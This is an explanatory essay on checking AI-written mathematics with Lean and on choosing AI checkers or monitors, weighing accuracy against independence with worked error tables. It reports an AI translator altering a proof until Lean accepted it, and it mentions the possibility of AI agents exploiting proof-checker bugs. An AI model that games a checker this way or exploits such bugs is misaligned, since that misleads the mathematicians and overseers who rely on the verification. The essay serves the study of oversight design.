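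However, Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one its author meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version carelessly stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

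In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 results with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary. Lean's kernel was correct to accept the code in such cases, but a reader would be mistaken to think it had verified the whole paper.

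An expert can usually check a short statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal version of the theorem that classifies finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of them. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important class of these groups. People still have much less to check than if they had to read the whole proof, but it can be a lot of work.

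A correct Lean proof also does not guarantee that the written proof it came from is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it passes. They show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the written one. If the Lean statement is the intended one, the theorem is still proved, but mathematicians building on the written argument have to check it separately.

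### When two proof checkers fail together

Kernels can have faults too, so Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of an independent checker called nanoda. Lean's creator traced this to two unrelated bugs (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The official kernel failed to check one part of the proof. Nanoda did check it, but an expression in that part triggered a different bug in nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had adapted that part of the official design.

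In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the incident to question the value of independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had passed, and compared the extra checker to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model had found several more bugs in the official kernel, and that nanoda had caught them all.

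Those bugs came from a deliberate search, so they do not show how often a second checker helps with ordinary proofs. But they are good evidence that the two kernels usually fail differently. The Collatz proof is a poor guide to how often they fail together, because it was built to pass the checks. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to.

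Breitner also supervised the creation of con-leche, a Lean checker that comes close to Littlewood and Rushby's idea of a possibly perfect system. Claude models wrote the program and a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that the proof assumes standard set theory is consistent, and that bugs in the compiler or other software that runs con-leche could still cause errors. Lean's developers added a version in another programming language, Rust, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

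A language model is thus a poor candidate for a possibly perfect checker, but it can write one. Confidence in that checker then comes from the proof and the kernel that checked the proof, not from the model's judgement.

### Accuracy or difference?

Lean is both very different from a language model and very accurate. In other settings, developers may have to accept a less accurate checker to get a more different one. There is a strong case against doing so, because two systems cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. Suppose the checked system is wrong on 10% of cases and a closely related checker on only 2%. Even if the checker erred only where the first system was also wrong, it would miss just a fifth of that system's errors. An independent checker that is wrong on 20% of cases would miss as many, and would also wrongly flag a fifth of the correct outputs.

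The table shows what happens to 10,000 yes-or-no cases if the correlation (ρ) between the related checker's errors and the checked system's errors is 0.3.

| Checked system's error rate | Checker | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Related, 2% wrong | 146 of 1,000 | 54 |
| 10% | Independent, 20% wrong | 200 of 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 2% | Related, 2% wrong | 63 of 200 | 137 |
| 2% | Independent, 20% wrong | 40 of 200 | 1,960 |

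A checker's origin hardly matters when it is much more accurate than the system it checks, as in the top half of the table. This is a good reason to have a developer's strongest model check its weaker ones, even if they are closely related.

The choice is harder when the two are equally accurate, as when a developer's best model checks its own work. The independent checker then catches 23 more errors but raises 1,823 more false alarms, or about 79 for each extra error. At five minutes per alarm, people would spend more than six hours on false alarms for each extra error caught. That may be worthwhile to catch an action that could destroy a company's data, but not to catch a minor bug.

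Experiments with real models support the case for accuracy. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, no combination of models was more reliable than the best single one. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a pair for low correlation could increase false agreement. But Chen's results suggest that using different models helps when they are similarly accurate, since a vote among three such models did better than a vote among three attempts by the best one.

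The accuracy argument also depends on measuring accuracy correctly. If the people who write a test share a misconception with both models, the models' scores will be too high on the cases where a different checker would help. Developers know a checker's accuracy only for the kinds of cases they have tested. A related checker that is wrong on 2% of ordinary cases may be wrong on a far larger share of the rare cases that the first system gets wrong.

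Making a checker more different from the system it checks also creates disagreements, which are useful only if somebody can settle them. When two Lean kernels disagree, experts can trace the dispute to a particular step and a written rule. Hübener and colleagues suggest that an aircraft monitor could warn the pilots, who would know whether they had just hit a gust, instead of switching automatically to a simpler control program. This wouldn't work on an aircraft without a pilot. Two language models may also disagree about whether an experiment supports its conclusion. If no person involved can judge, the developer has to stop the work, ignore the warning or ask another model, which may share the first one's mistake.

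Developers can combine checkers, using their most accurate model for general review and adding narrow programs for the few actions they can define exactly and most need to prevent. A narrow program adds few false alarms if its rule closely matches the danger, and it can work without analyzing everything else the agent does.
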